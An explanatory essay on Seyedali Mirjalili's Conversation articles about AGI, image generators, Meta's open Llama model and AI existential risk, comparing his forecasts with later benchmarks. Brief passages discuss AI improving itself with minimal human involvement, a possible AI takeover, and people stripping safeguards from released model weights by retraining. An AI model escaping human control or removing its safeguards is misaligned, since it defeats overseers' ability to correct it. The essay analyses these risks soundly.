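# Seyedali Mirjalili on artificial general intelligence: his articles in The Conversation

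## Who is Seyedali Mirjalili, and what has he written about AGI?

Seyedali Mirjalili is a professor of artificial intelligence at Torrens University Australia and is among the most cited researchers in optimisation, his field. Since 2023 he has also written for The Conversation, a website where academics explain their subjects to the general public. His pieces there cover image generators, Meta's Llama models, traffic lights and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI with the full range of human intellectual ability. In April 2023 he wrote that AGI was a certainty. That piece, about 190 words long, is the only one he has written there that addresses the question directly.

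### What The Conversation meant by AGI

In *Will AI ever reach human-level intelligence?* (2023), The Conversation put one question to five academics. The editor's introduction defined AGI as "the point where AI can tackle any intellectual task a human can" and said it had not arrived, because current models lacked human traits such as true creativity and emotional awareness.

This is a demanding standard, mostly because of the word "any". A system that beat every human at mathematics, programming and medical diagnosis but could not work out why a colleague was upset would arguably fall short. The standard is also loose, because the editor, who offered the wording "for simplicity", did not say whether "a human" means a typical adult or the best specialist alive, or how to test whether a system meets the standard.

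Mirjalili did not define AGI himself. He used the term once, in the last sentence of his answer. Elsewhere he wrote of "more generalised AI" and "human-like cognitive abilities", which may or may not mean the same thing. Anyone who wants to compare his forecast with an actual system therefore has to use the editor's definition, which may not match what he meant.

Companies and other researchers define AGI differently. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", a wording that appears in the University of Edinburgh's article *GPT-5*. Under this definition, a system must outperform people, not just match them, but only at most of the tasks that somebody would pay for. A machine with no emotional awareness could qualify if most of that work doesn't require it.

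Some older standards for AGI require machines to do physical tasks. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* cites a 1970 prediction by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who expected machines that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight. It also describes the "coffee test", often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to walk into a stranger's home and make coffee. By contrast, The Conversation's definition covers only intellectual tasks.

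Four academics at the University of California San Diego argued in a comment for Nature that AGI already exists, as Erika Johnson reported for the university. They meant an AI that reasons, learns and solves problems at levels comparable to humans, which is much less demanding than an AI that can do "any intellectual task". People can therefore agree about what today's systems can do and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

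### His post and his field

Mirjalili's post at Torrens is a research professorship in its Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research and Optimisation. He has a master's degree from Universiti Teknologi Malaysia and a doctorate in computer science from Griffith University in Queensland. He also holds distinguished professorships in Hungary and the Czech Republic.

Optimisation is the search for the best solution, or a good enough one, when there are too many candidates to try them all. An example is finding the dimensions of a beam that carry a given load with the least steel. Mirjalili designs general-purpose search methods modelled on animal behaviour. In the Grey Wolf Optimizer (2014), the program scatters candidate solutions at random, scores each one, and treats the best three as the leaders of a pack. Every candidate then moves to a new position calculated from those of the three leaders,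 with a random deviation that shrinks each round, so the search ranges widely at first and narrows later. The Whale Optimization Algorithm (2016) is similar, with a spiral movement based on the way humpback whales circle their prey. Both methods need only a score for each candidate, which helps to explain why people have applied them so widely in science and industry.

None of this work involves building or testing large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, which developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Training a language model is also an optimisation problem, but developers solve it by calculating which small change to each of billions of parameters would reduce the model's errors. Methods like the Grey Wolf Optimizer don't use that information and suit problems with far fewer variables.

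He has done some work with language models, though. Torrens University Australia's list of his co-authored papers from 2026 includes a review of agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision) and a paper on a detector of toxic language in online games. He and his colleagues made the detector by distilling a large language model, that is, by training a smaller model on the larger one's outputs. But language models are not among the research interests on his profile, which include evolutionary computation, feature selection and neural networks, and he is known mainly for the search algorithms.

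That matters for the description of him that readers are most likely to see. Torrens says he has been the number-one AI researcher on "Stanford University's World's Top Scientists list" since 2023, but does not explain the ranking. The list usually known by this name is a database that John Ioannidis of Stanford and his colleagues compile from Scopus, an index of academic publications. It ranks researchers by a composite of citation measures, including total citations and the h-index, which is the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. The composite also adjusts for co-authorship and gives weight to papers on which the researcher was the sole, first or last author.

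The ranking counts how often other academics cite him, and they cite him mostly for optimisation. In February 2024, Exaly's *List of Publications by Year* (2024) showed 76,265 citations for his work; Torrens now puts the total above 160,000. On the Exaly list, the grey wolf paper had 11,382 citations and the whale paper 8,099, together about a quarter of that list's total, and the next two papers also introduced optimisation algorithms. These counts are strong evidence that researchers find his algorithms useful, but very little evidence about whether he can forecast AGI.

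The Conversation accepts only academics and researchers "writing within their field of professional expertise", and turns away authors from companies, think tanks and government agencies. Whether Mirjalili was writing within his field in April 2023 depends on how broadly one defines it. The label under his name was "AI and Swarm Intelligence", which is the study of AI and of how many simple units can solve a problem together. The other four contributors' labels didn't mention language models either. Their fields were philosophy of technology, computational neuroscience, data science, and machine learning and AI alignment, and it isn't obvious which discipline, if any, trains people to predict AGI.

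### His articles in The Conversation

Torrens keeps a list of his media appearances. As it stood on 1 September 2026, it held eight pieces from The Conversation. In date order:

- April 2023, *Will AI ever reach human-level intelligence?* One of five short answers to that question. This is the only piece directly about AGI.
- July 2023, *If AI image generators are so smart*. On why the image generators of the time botched lettering and drew the wrong number of things. He does not mention AGI, but the article bears on it as an account of what AI still did badly.
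- August 2024, *Meta just launched the largest 'open' AI model in history*. On Llama 3.1, a language model whose trained parameters anyone can download. It bears on AGI indirectly, through his judgement of a leading company's model.
- August 2024, *From climate change to landfill*, with Ehsan Noroozinejad of Western Sydney University. On AI as a remedy for environmental problems and as a cause of them. Not about AGI.
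- October 2025, *Does AI pose an existential risk?* Another short answer among five, this time on whether AI could destroy civilisation. It bears on AGI indirectly, since the danger he describes does not depend on it.
- October 2025, *What is AI poisoning?* On the corruption of language models through malicious files in their training data. Not about AGI.
- June 2026, *Your AI habit is wasting precious resources*. On people who use powerful chatbots for jobs that need much less. Not about AGI.
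- July 2026, *AI-powered traffic lights trialled*. On a Queensland council's plan to let AI control the signals at one intersection. Not about AGI.

Apart from the two short answers, these articles are about AI that people already use, and the most recent have moved further from AGI. The traffic-light article is the closest to his own research. A signal controller has to balance drivers' waiting time against that of bus passengers, cyclists and schoolchildren, and problems with several competing goals are one of his listed specialities. Mirjalili writes that the hard part is "deciding whose time matters most". An optimisation method cannot decide that, because it only searches for the best score on a scale that somebody has already chosen.

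He has also commented publicly outside The Conversation. Torrens lists a TEDx talk on what AI can learn from animal behaviour, an ABC News item on the 2023 call for a six-month pause in AI development, and a few other broadcasts and news stories.

### The five-experts format

Both short answers belong to a regular feature, "We asked five experts". An editor picks a yes-or-no question, collects a reply of about 200 words from each of five academics, and writes an introduction that includes the tally. ScienceAlert, which republished the April 2023 piece, credits it to Noor Gillani, The Conversation's technology editor, with each answer under its author's name. The format was slightly tighter by October 2025, when each reply in *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) opened with "Yes" or "No" beneath a one-line headline. Mirjalili's reply was about 175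 words long.

An ordinary article on The Conversation is about 800 words long, according to Lund University's staff guide to the site, *The Conversation*. Mirjalili's two answers together are less than half that length.

The format quickly shows readers a range of opinions but does little to explain why anyone holds them. Mirjalili's 2023 answer cites no study and gives no date, and none of the five contributors replies to another. The tally also leaves out differences between the answers. "Five out of five said yes" in 2023, but the neuroscientist Christina Maher thought that human-level AI was perhaps not coming soon, and Marcel Scharth, the contributor from machine learning, found a 50% chance of it by 2059 plausible. Both claims differ from Mirjalili's "certainty". Five invited academics are also not a poll, so the move from five yeses on AGI to three noes out of five on existential risk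 is not evidence that expert opinion changed. The two panels answered different questions, and Mirjalili was the only person on both.

The word limit is also a reason not to infer much from what he left out. He may have a date, a definition or an answer to the obvious objections in mind but have had no room to include it.

The Conversation lets other sites republish its articles, and the copies can omit contributors' names. Swinburne University of Technology, which employs one of the contributors to the 2023 article, carries a copy that includes all five answers but doesn't say who wrote each one, so its readers cannot tell which answer is Mirjalili's.

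Michael Timothy Bennett and Elija Perrier, not Mirjalili, wrote The Conversation's well-known article on OpenAI's o3, which the news site PsyPost republished as *AI reaches human-level performance on general intelligence test* (Bennett and Perrier, 2025). The o3 system is a reasoning model, a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. The article covers its result on ARC-AGI, the sort of evidence on which a reader might want Mirjalili's opinion. ARC-AGI is a series of benchmarks, begun by the French researcher François Chollet in 2019, that test whether a system can work out unfamiliar rules from a few examples. According to the note at the end of the article, Bennett was a doctoral student at the Australian National University and Perrier was a research fellow at the Stanford Center for Responsible Quantum Technology.

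Torrens's list of 1 September 2026 has no article by Mirjalili on o3, its predecessor o1, the later GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, or ARC-AGI. Web searches for his name with o3 and with GPT-5 found nothing by him either. He may have written about one of them since September, or outside The Conversation.

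## What did he say AGI would require, and why did he think it certain?

In his April 2023 answer, Mirjalili reasoned that machines had already done things people thought only humans could do, and he expected them to do the rest. He thought a few abilities were still missing and that better algorithms would supply them.

### The argument

The editor asked whether AI would ever reach human-level intelligence, and Mirjalili went further, writing, "I believe AI will surpass human intelligence." In the text that ScienceAlert carries, he recalls that many people once thought only humans could play computer games, recognise images or create content, and that technology proved them wrong. He credits better and more widely used algorithms, and plenty of data and computing power. "If we follow the same trajectory", he writes, more generalised AI is "no longer a possibility, but a certainty of the future".

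He gave intuition, empathy and creativity as examples of things AI had not yet managed. He said "breakthroughs in algorithms" would bring them, but didn't say what sort. The list in the editor's introduction for The Conversation overlaps with his but doesn't include intuition.

Creativity is an awkward requirement because he had just listed content creation among the tasks machines could already do. Presumably he meant that a program can write a passable poem without being original. But he didn't draw that distinction, so it is unclear what a creative machine would do that the systems of 2023 did not.

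The last step was self-improvement. He said that once AI had "such human-like cognitive abilities", there would be a snowball effect, and AI systems would improve themselves with "minimal to no human involvement". He didn't explain why the human-like abilities had to come first. Designing a better learning algorithm takes mostly mathematics and programming, and a system might be very good at both without having any empathy. In that case, self-improvement could come before AGI and help to cause it.

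He ended by calling AGI "a significant challenge" with ethical and societal implications, but he named no particular danger. On the October 2025 panel of Snoswell and colleagues, he identified human misuse as one.

### Does past progress make AGI certain?

He claimed AGI was certain only if the trajectory continues, and he gave no reason to think it must. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) recounts two earlier "AI winters", periods when progress stalled and funding fell. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. Instead, a 1973 report to the British government was so negative about the field's prospects that funding fell sharply. The second winter came in the late 1980s, after expert systems (programs that apply rules written by human specialists) kept failing on unfamiliar cases. Someone extrapolating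 from the progress of 1965 or 1985 could have made Mirjalili's claim with about as much justification.

Mitchell's history also supports Mirjalili's view, though. In the 1980s, researchers could not scale neural networks up from simple problems to complex ones. From around 2010 they could, thanks to huge datasets, fast parallel chips and better training methods, the same ingredients Mirjalili listed. The stall delayed the field by decades but didn't end it, and since Mirjalili gave no date, a delay does not refute him.

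Another weakness is that all his examples are successes. He recalled people who wrongly predicted that machines would never succeed, but not those who wrongly predicted that they soon would. Mitchell gives many examples of the latter, including the car companies that promised self-driving cars by 2020.

Even an unbroken run of successes doesn't make the next one certain. After n successes in n attempts, Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of (n + 1)/(n + 2) for the chance that the next attempt succeeds. Three successes give 80%, and it takes 98 in a row to reach 99%. The rule also assumes that the next task resembles the earlier ones. The tasks that machines still couldn't do in 2023 were probably harder for them, or they would have been doing them already.

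The self-driving forecasts were wrong about timing, but they don't show that a machine cannot drive. And not all the successes he cites were on tasks that are easy for computers. Moravec's paradox, which Mitchell discusses, is that it is comparatively easy to get a computer to do well on intelligence tests and very hard to give it the perception of a one-year-old. Image recognition is a perception task, and machines learned to do it anyway, so it supports Mirjalili's argument much better than games do.

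Mitchell's most serious objection is to the belief that every improvement on a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence. She calls this the first-step fallacy, a term the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. People hailed IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as a first step, but it could only play chess. Even a thousand separate programs that each beat humans at one task would not amount to a single system that could take on an unfamiliar one.

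Mirjalili could have answered this by pointing out that, by April 2023, a single language model could write essays, translate and program without a separate design for each job. Progress that widens the range of one system is much better evidence for generality than a list of specialist programs.

Mirjalili says AGI is "just a matter of time" but gives no date, so his prediction can't be proved false in any particular year. The abilities he says AI lacks don't provide a test either, since he didn't say how anyone would recognise intuition in a machine. Mitchell warns about "wishful mnemonics", the habit of naming programs and benchmarks after the human abilities their makers hope for. Systems have beaten human scores on tests of "reading comprehension" without comprehending what they read in any general sense, and people could make the same mistake with a benchmark called "empathy". Leaving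 out the date was wise, given what happened to Simon's prediction, but Mirjalili's argument supports saying that AGI is very likely to arrive eventually, not that its arrival is a "certainty".

### Five yeses, for different reasons

Marcel Scharth's argument is more robust, because it doesn't rely on a trend that an AI winter could interrupt. Humans exist, so the laws of physics allow flexible intelligence, and he saw no fundamental reason why a machine could not perform the necessary computations. But this shows only that AGI is possible. Scharth thought the systems of 2023 were "nowhere near" mastering the range of domains that AGI would need, and that the path to it would probably require unpredictable breakthroughs. Mirjalili was counting on breakthroughs too, but he wrote as if they were sure to arrive. Scharth found the median forecast of 2032 on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, too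 optimistic, and preferred the 2059 estimate from a 2022 survey of experts.

Christina Maher thought AI still lacked critical reasoning and an understanding of emotion. She argued that since humans learn both during childhood, AI probably can too, and maybe faster. But she also called these traits "inherent", which weakens her argument, because a machine that copied only children's learning would lack whatever evolution had built into their brains.

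Some people doubt that AI could be intelligent without being conscious. The philosopher Paul Formosa replied that intelligence is a matter of what a system can do, such as learning, reasoning and using tools, and that a machine might do all of it with no inner experience. Mirjalili listed empathy as a requirement but didn't say what he meant by it. A machine could have empathy on Formosa's view if it means noticing that someone is upset and responding well, but better algorithms might never be enough if it means feeling something.

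Dana Rezazadegan's answer is the closest to his. Like him, she said AI could mimic but not match creativity, emotional intelligence and intuition, and she expected AI to improve itself after a certain point. But she blamed AI's limits on small, biased datasets and a lack of computing power, and she expected quantum computers to overcome them. So far AI has improved a great deal on conventional chips.

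Her yes was also qualified. She gave AI a high chance of reaching "something similar to" general human intelligence, perhaps without matching every aspect of it. Formosa likewise required proficiency across "enough" of the domains of human intelligence. The editor's definition requires AI to handle *any* intellectual task, so at least two of the five who said yes were answering an easier question than the one in the introduction.

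### A smaller forecast that has come due

In July 2023 Mirjalili made a prediction that is much easier to check. He was explaining why image generators such as Midjourney and DALL-E 2 could produce a convincing scene but fail when asked for five soda cans, a girl holding up ten fingers or the KFC logo.

Mirjalili wrote that an image generator learns to associate words with combinations of shapes. People don't mind a slightly wrong angle where two lines meet to form the tip of a pencil or the roof of a house, but they notice at once if a letter or the number of fingers on a hand is wrong. Letters also come in a huge range of styles and arrangements, and the hands in training photographs are often small, half hidden or holding something. The generator also has no abstract concept of "four", so when asked for four apples, it relies on pictures of apples in many different quantities. He thought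 the main cause of these errors was too little training data, and he expected that better training and better technology would "likely" fix them. Until then, paid subscriptions would probably give better results.

His explanation of the spelling mistakes left out a cause that had already been published. *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (Liu, Garrette and colleagues, 2022) examined the text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers for the image model. Most encoders cut text into chunks and replace each chunk with an ID. A common word is often a single chunk, so the encoder never receives its letters. The encoder in Google's Imagen could spell only 66% of the most common English words, while one that reads text byte by byte managed 98%. The researchers then trained several image models on the same pictures with different encoders. The models with access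 to letters beat competing systems by more than 30 percentage points on rare words, despite training on far fewer examples. So part of the problem was that the generator had little information about how to spell the word it was drawing, and adding more pictures is an inefficient way to supply it.

Still, developers acted on Mirjalili's diagnosis. Alibaba's *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes artificial training images that make up for the scarcity of text in natural ones. In *SeFi-Image* (2026), the SeFi Team blamed past failures largely on insufficient data and inaccurate captions, and added 28 million artificial text images to 450 million ordinary ones. For the simplest artificial images, a program writes a sentence on a plain background and the caption quotes it exactly.

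The remedy came fairly quickly. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI releases new image model*, reported for Fortune that Google's Nano Banana Pro, released that November, could cleanly handle text in images, which had been "a thorny problem" for years. Models also got better at counting small numbers of objects. On GenEval, a benchmark that asks for at most four objects, *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) lists counting scores of 44% for Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2022), 85% for GPT-Image-1 (2025) and 89% for Qwen-Image (2025). The true figures may be higher, because the automatic grader makes mistakes. In an audit of one system's output, *EPIC* (2026) found that 35 of the 41 images the grader had failed for counting were correct. His advice about subscriptions is also out of date. *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) announced that OpenAI's newest image model was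 available to ChatGPT users on every tier, although OpenAI offers a more precise version only to developers.

Image generators do worse with large numbers. In *NumBench*, Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026) asked nine systems for between 1 and 100 objects and scored how close each count was on a scale from 0 to 1. The open model FLUX.2 [dev] fell from 0.56 for requests of up to 25 objects to 0.08 for requests above 75. No commercial system scored above 0.16 in that top range, though the OpenAI images dated from early 2025 and came from an older model. The scores for large numbers are also rough, because the human counters often disagreed on them.

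Wadhwa and colleagues offer a partial explanation that doesn't involve a concept of "four". In their model, a picture has M distinguishable places, and the generator puts each of n objects in a random place, regardless of where the others are. Objects that land in the same place merge. When n is small compared with M, the expected number of objects lost is about n(n − 1)/2M, which grows roughly with the square of the number requested. With 100 places, the average loss is 0.06 of an apple when four are requested and about ten apples when fifty are requested. The model correctly predicts that prompts for a grid do better than prompts for a scene or a random arrangement, but it cannot explain why generators sometimes draw too many objects.

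Most systems still fail on the hardest requests. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) contains 801 deliberately difficult prompts, such as one for 23 dice that add up to 131. Nano Banana Pro, the best of the image models, fully satisfied 23.9% of the prompts that the graders could score, with 41.5% on text and 17.1% on quantities. GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9% overall, or 33.0% when a language model rewrote the prompts first.

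OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better still, at 40.5%. It drew the pictures by writing computer code, and the results were less attractive. In 2023 Mirjalili thought accurate text and quantities would demand "highly optimised and tailored networks", but on these prompts a model built for much broader work beat the specialised image generators. This is modest evidence against the first-step objection, because skill at programming carried over to drawing.

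## How did he judge AI companies' claims and the dangers of their models?

Mirjalili has written more about Meta, the owner of Facebook, than about any other AI company. He welcomed its Llama 3.1 model in August 2024 but pointed out that it was less open than its label suggested. In October 2025 he wrote that AI could destroy civilisation, mainly because of what people might do with it.

### Meta's "open" model

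Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone can download them. Ten days after its release, in *Meta just launched the largest 'open' AI model in history* (2024), Mirjalili called Meta "a pioneer of open-source AI". He said the company was doing what OpenAI had promised to do at its launch in 2015, to develop AI for the benefit of humanity as a whole. He also welcomed the access Llama gave. Researchers, startups and other small organisations can use it without paying the enormous cost of training a large model.

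The title has "open" in quotation marks, presumably because Meta kept the training data private. Mirjalili says this makes the model "not fully open". He still calls it open-source, although it doesn't meet his own description of open-source AI, in which everyone can see both the code and the dataset.

The missing data weakens his case for Llama, because he thought perhaps the most important benefit of openness was that outsiders could look for biases and vulnerabilities. With the parameters, a researcher can run the model on any prompt, study its internal calculations and retrain it. Without the data, nobody outside Meta can check whether a benchmark's questions were also in the training set, so a high score might partly reflect memory. He complained that OpenAI published neither data nor code, which made ChatGPT "impossible for regulators to audit". Llama solves only part of that problem.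 But "impossible" is too strong, since anyone can test a closed model by asking it questions, and a law could give regulators access that the public doesn't have.

He also doesn't mention the licence. *The State of the Art Is Open*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that the licence allowed commercial use only by companies with up to 700 million monthly users. Larger ones might have to negotiate with Meta. The limit hardly matters to a startup, but it gave Meta some control over its biggest rivals, which is not what most people mean by open source.

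Mirjalili was more careful about Llama 3.1 405B's performance than about its size. PhoneArena's *Meta presents open source Llama 3.1* quotes Meta as saying "we believe" the model was the world's largest openly available foundation model. Mirjalili dropped the hedge and called it the largest in history. TechRound's *Meta Launches Largest Open-Source AI Model to Date* made a similar claim in its headline, but its text called the model only the most significant in recent years. Size was also a poor guide to ability. According to *The State of the Art Is Open*, the French company Mistral announced a model at about the same time with less than a third as many parameters and similar scores on a number of benchmarks. On performance, Mirjalili said that Llama did not beat its rivals on every metric but did better than existing closed models on certain tasks, such as reasoning and coding. He named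 no benchmark, so readers could not check this.

Most of his worries about open models concern security. Quality control is usually low, he writes, and hackers can study the code and data for weaknesses. People can also adapt a model for malicious purposes, for instance by retraining it on material from the dark web. He asks how to safeguard open models against misuse but does not answer the question.

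He thought that democratising AI would take governance, openness and accessibility, by which he meant affordable computing and easy tools. Llama 3.1 405B did badly on accessibility because, as he noted, it needed powerful hardware. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the model takes up about 810 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory. A small organisation could avoid the cost of training it but still had to pay to run it.

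Meta later wavered in its commitment to open models. It mixed open and proprietary releases for about a year, then promised in August 2026 to open its Muse Spark 1.2 model, as Nolan reported in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (2026). It released the model's parameters that October under a licence with "limited commercial terms", according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

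The Llama article doesn't mention AGI, although Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had announced in January 2024 that he intended to build it. He also wanted to "open source it responsibly", as Nover reported in *Why Meta opened up*. Applied to AGI, Mirjalili's arguments support both releasing the parameters and withholding them. Outside scrutiny would be far more valuable than it is for Llama, but the parameters would also be far more valuable to anyone who wanted to misuse them. He doesn't say which should take priority.

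### The call for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. As Information Age reported in *Experts demand time out in AI race*, the signatories, who included Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, wanted the labs to use the time to work on shared safety protocols. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not pause quickly. They warned of propaganda, the automation of "all the jobs" and "loss of control of our civilisation".

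Mirjalili gave several interviews about it. His website summarises one of them in the third person. According to the summary, he agreed with the concerns but thought that stopping AI development was "not feasible". He wanted governments to work together on rules for responsible use and saw a growing need for systems that can tell real content from AI-generated content. He was also optimistic that AI could help with climate change and poverty.

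His objection seems aimed at a bigger proposal than the letter's. The institute said it was not asking for a complete halt, and in early 2023 only a handful of companies could have trained a model more powerful than GPT-4. There were decent reasons to doubt that even this limited pause would work. A company that expected its rivals to cheat would have been tempted to cheat too, and a lab could have spent the six months preparing a bigger training run. The summary doesn't give his reasons, so it is unclear whether he had these in mind.

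The same website lists a newspaper article with the headline "Future of AI 'more R2-D2 than Terminator'" and describes him as confident that robots won't take people's jobs or kill them.

### Militarisation and surveillance

In October 2025 The Conversation asked Mirjalili whether AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. He answered yes. The introduction to the piece, by Snoswell and colleagues, cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI will lead to human extinction within three decades, but Mirjalili gave no probability. He was "more concerned" that humans would use AI to destroy civilisation than that AI would do so autonomously by taking over, and he thought the clearest path was "militarisation and pervasive surveillance".

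He expected that AI in weapons would reduce human control and lead to an arms race. He thought tying AI to national security might even cause "an AI-driven world war" if governments managed it badly. He had no room to explain how, but speed is a likely factor. If one country's weapons can choose targets in seconds, its rival has a reason to stop waiting for a human to approve each strike. Officers on both sides then have less time to check whether an alarm is false. This danger doesn't depend much on AGI, because a system can fire by mistake without having general intelligence.

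He says much less about surveillance. Presumably he means that a government able to watch everyone could make itself impossible to remove. That would be terrible, but it's debatable whether it would count as the collapse of civilisation, and he doesn't argue that it would.

His main proposal was to sort AI systems into risk categories, limit how armed forces may use them and require human oversight where the risk is high. The European Union's AI Act already classifies systems by risk, but it exempts those used only for military purposes, the uses that worry him most. He also wanted developers to test systems rigorously "at every step", align their objectives with human values and keep them under human control. He wanted AI to represent the truth without bias or an agenda, but added that this would not be enough.

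All of this depends on enforcement. He asked for "globally enforced guardrails" to keep AI systems away from bad actors, which looks at least as hard to achieve as the pause he had called unfeasible in 2023. The pause needed a few companies to cooperate for six months, while limits on military AI need rival governments to keep cooperating and to let somebody inspect their weapons. He could reply that governments accept rules more readily than a halt because rules let them go on developing AI, but a country that feared losing an arms race would still have a strong motive to cheat.

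Such guardrails also fit badly with his enthusiasm for Llama. Once a company publishes a model's parameters, it cannot get them back, and anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards with further training. One way to reconcile the two positions is to let companies publish low-risk models but require them to keep dangerous ones private. His risk categories could be used to separate the two groups, but he applied them to defence without mentioning open models.

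### The other four answers

Niusha Shafiabady, who studies computational intelligence at Australian Catholic University, was the only other person to answer yes. She considered today's AI narrow but thought that leading models were quickly becoming more general, which would make large-scale misuse more likely and could erode human control. Shafiabady cited surveys in which machine-learning researchers put the chance of an extinction-level outcome this century at a median of about 5%. She proposed enforceable "red lines", testing before release and independent evaluation, which resemble Mirjalili's remedies. But she thought the danger grows as AI becomes more capable, whereas he thought it depends mostly on who uses AI and for what.

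Two of the three experts who answered no pointed to the limits of language models. Simon Coghlan, a digital ethicist at the University of Melbourne, wrote that these models lack a reliable grasp of logic, facts and concepts. He saw little evidence of a devastating superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every intellectual task) "any time soon", though he did not rule out a breakthrough. He worried that talk of superintelligence would distract people from climate change and from AI's present harms, such as biased automated decisions. Aaron Snoswell, who studies AI accountability at Queensland University of Technology, went further. He called current systems "stochastic parrots", a common phrase for programs that recombine patterns in text without understanding it, and said mounting evidence showed that their foundation was "incompatible with reasoned thought". The mathematical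 proofs that AI produced in 2026 make that claim very hard to defend.

Even if Coghlan and Snoswell had been right about language models, they would not have refuted Mirjalili, because their argument is about an AI that outsmarts humanity and he was more worried about armies and governments. Snoswell's description of AI as "brittle" and "unreliable" supports Mirjalili's concern, since connecting an unreliable system to a missile is dangerous.

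The third expert to answer no was Sarah Vivienne Bentley of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, whose argument doesn't depend on what AI can do. She argued that humans write the code, pay for the development and make the regulations, so if there is a threat, it would appear to be "human, not machine". Snoswell likewise wrote that existential risks, if they are anywhere, are "in our decisions". Mirjalili mostly agreed, but unlike Bentley and Snoswell, he counted a catastrophe that people cause with AI as a risk from AI. They therefore disagreed partly about the wording of the question and partly about how bad things could get. Mirjalili thought that misuse could end civilisation, while neither Bentley nor Snoswell described such a disaster.

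### Does this fit his 2023 prediction?

In 2023 Mirjalili predicted that AI would surpass human intelligence and then improve itself almost without human help. His 2025 answer could be read as contradicting this. If AI systems more intelligent than people are designing their own successors, a takeover seems the obvious danger, yet he ranked it below human misuse. His remedies also assume that people will still be closely involved, but nobody can rigorously test a system "at every step" if the steps happen with hardly any human involvement. If AGI is a certainty, as he wrote in 2023, a plan for existential risk ought to cover what happens when it arrives.

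On a more charitable reading, the two answers are about different periods. He put no date on self-improving AI, while armies can already put AI into weapons, so it would make sense to worry about armies first. "More concerned" is also a comparison, so it doesn't mean that he dismissed the possibility of a takeover. If he had, he would have had little reason to ask for aligned objectives and continued human control. It is also consistent to predict that AI could improve itself without people and to recommend that people stay involved as a precaution.

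The charitable reading fits his wording better. If he meant that robots wouldn't turn on us of their own accord, it also explains how he could expect them not to kill us and still fear a world war. But he doesn't say whether a takeover would become the greater danger once AI no longer needed people to improve it, or how human control would survive.

The arms race he feared could also bring that period closer. A government that believed its rival was ahead would want to progress as fast as possible, and self-improving AI that needs little human work would be an obvious way to do so. Human misuse would then be one cause of an AI takeover, which worried him less than misuse did.

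## Would today's strongest models count as AGI by his standards?

Mirjalili doesn't appear to have compared any current model with his 2023 standards, so the comparison below is not his. He devoted an article to only one language model, Llama 3.1, which came out before the first reasoning models.

Today's strongest models probably don't meet the editor's 2023 definition of AGI as AI that can tackle any intellectual task a human can. They have shown creativity in mathematics, but they still need people to improve them. Whether they have empathy depends on what the word means, and nobody can say whether they have intuition, because Mirjalili never explained what he meant by it.

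### Learning a rule from a few examples

ARC-AGI is one of the best-known attempts to measure the "general" part of AGI. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a solver can't rely on having practised it before.

A puzzle shows a few grids next to their solutions, then one grid without a solution. Suppose every grid is three squares by three. In the first example, a red square moves from the top left to the bottom left corner. In the second, a blue square moves from the centre to the middle of the bottom row. In the third, a green square moves from the top right to the bottom right corner. The last grid has a yellow square in the middle of the top row. Most people would put it in the middle of the bottom row, because coloured squares seem to fall straight down.

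The rule "red, blue and green squares fall" also fits all three examples, but it gives no answer for yellow. In their article on o3, Bennett and Perrier argued that a solver should look for the "weakest" rule that works, roughly the one with the fewest unnecessary assumptions. They described ARC-AGI as a test of sample efficiency, or how many examples a system needs to handle something new. GPT-4 had learned from millions of examples of human text and was bad at uncommon tasks because it had fewer examples of them. They thought that until that changed, people would use AI only for very repetitive jobs and those where occasional failure doesn't matter.

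### What o3 scored

In December 2024, ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, tested a preview of o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 scored 75.7% when it sampled six answers per puzzle, and 87.5% when it sampled 1,024, which took about 172 times as much computing. GPT-4o had scored 5%. The larger run cost about $4,560 per puzzle, compared with the roughly $5 per puzzle that ARC Prize had paid people.

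Bennett and Perrier gave a single score of 85%, which matches neither run. An entrant needed 85% for ARC Prize's Grand Prize, and *OpenAI’s Latest Model Shows AGI Is Inevitable. Now What?* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Salib, 2024) gave it as the benchmark for human performance. Bennett and Perrier may have mistaken the threshold for the result.

They also wrote that o3 was on par with the average human, but whether it was depends on which human figure one uses. Bocconi University puts the average at 76%, which even the cheaper run roughly matched. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, well above both runs, though two people are too few to establish an average.

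Despite their headline, Bennett and Perrier did not conclude that o3 was AGI. OpenAI had trained it on ARC-AGI puzzles, and the two writers suspected that the underlying model might not be much better than earlier ones. o3 might be producing many chains of thought and choosing among them with a rule of thumb tuned to this test. They wanted to wait for the public release to find out whether o3 was about as adaptable as an average person.

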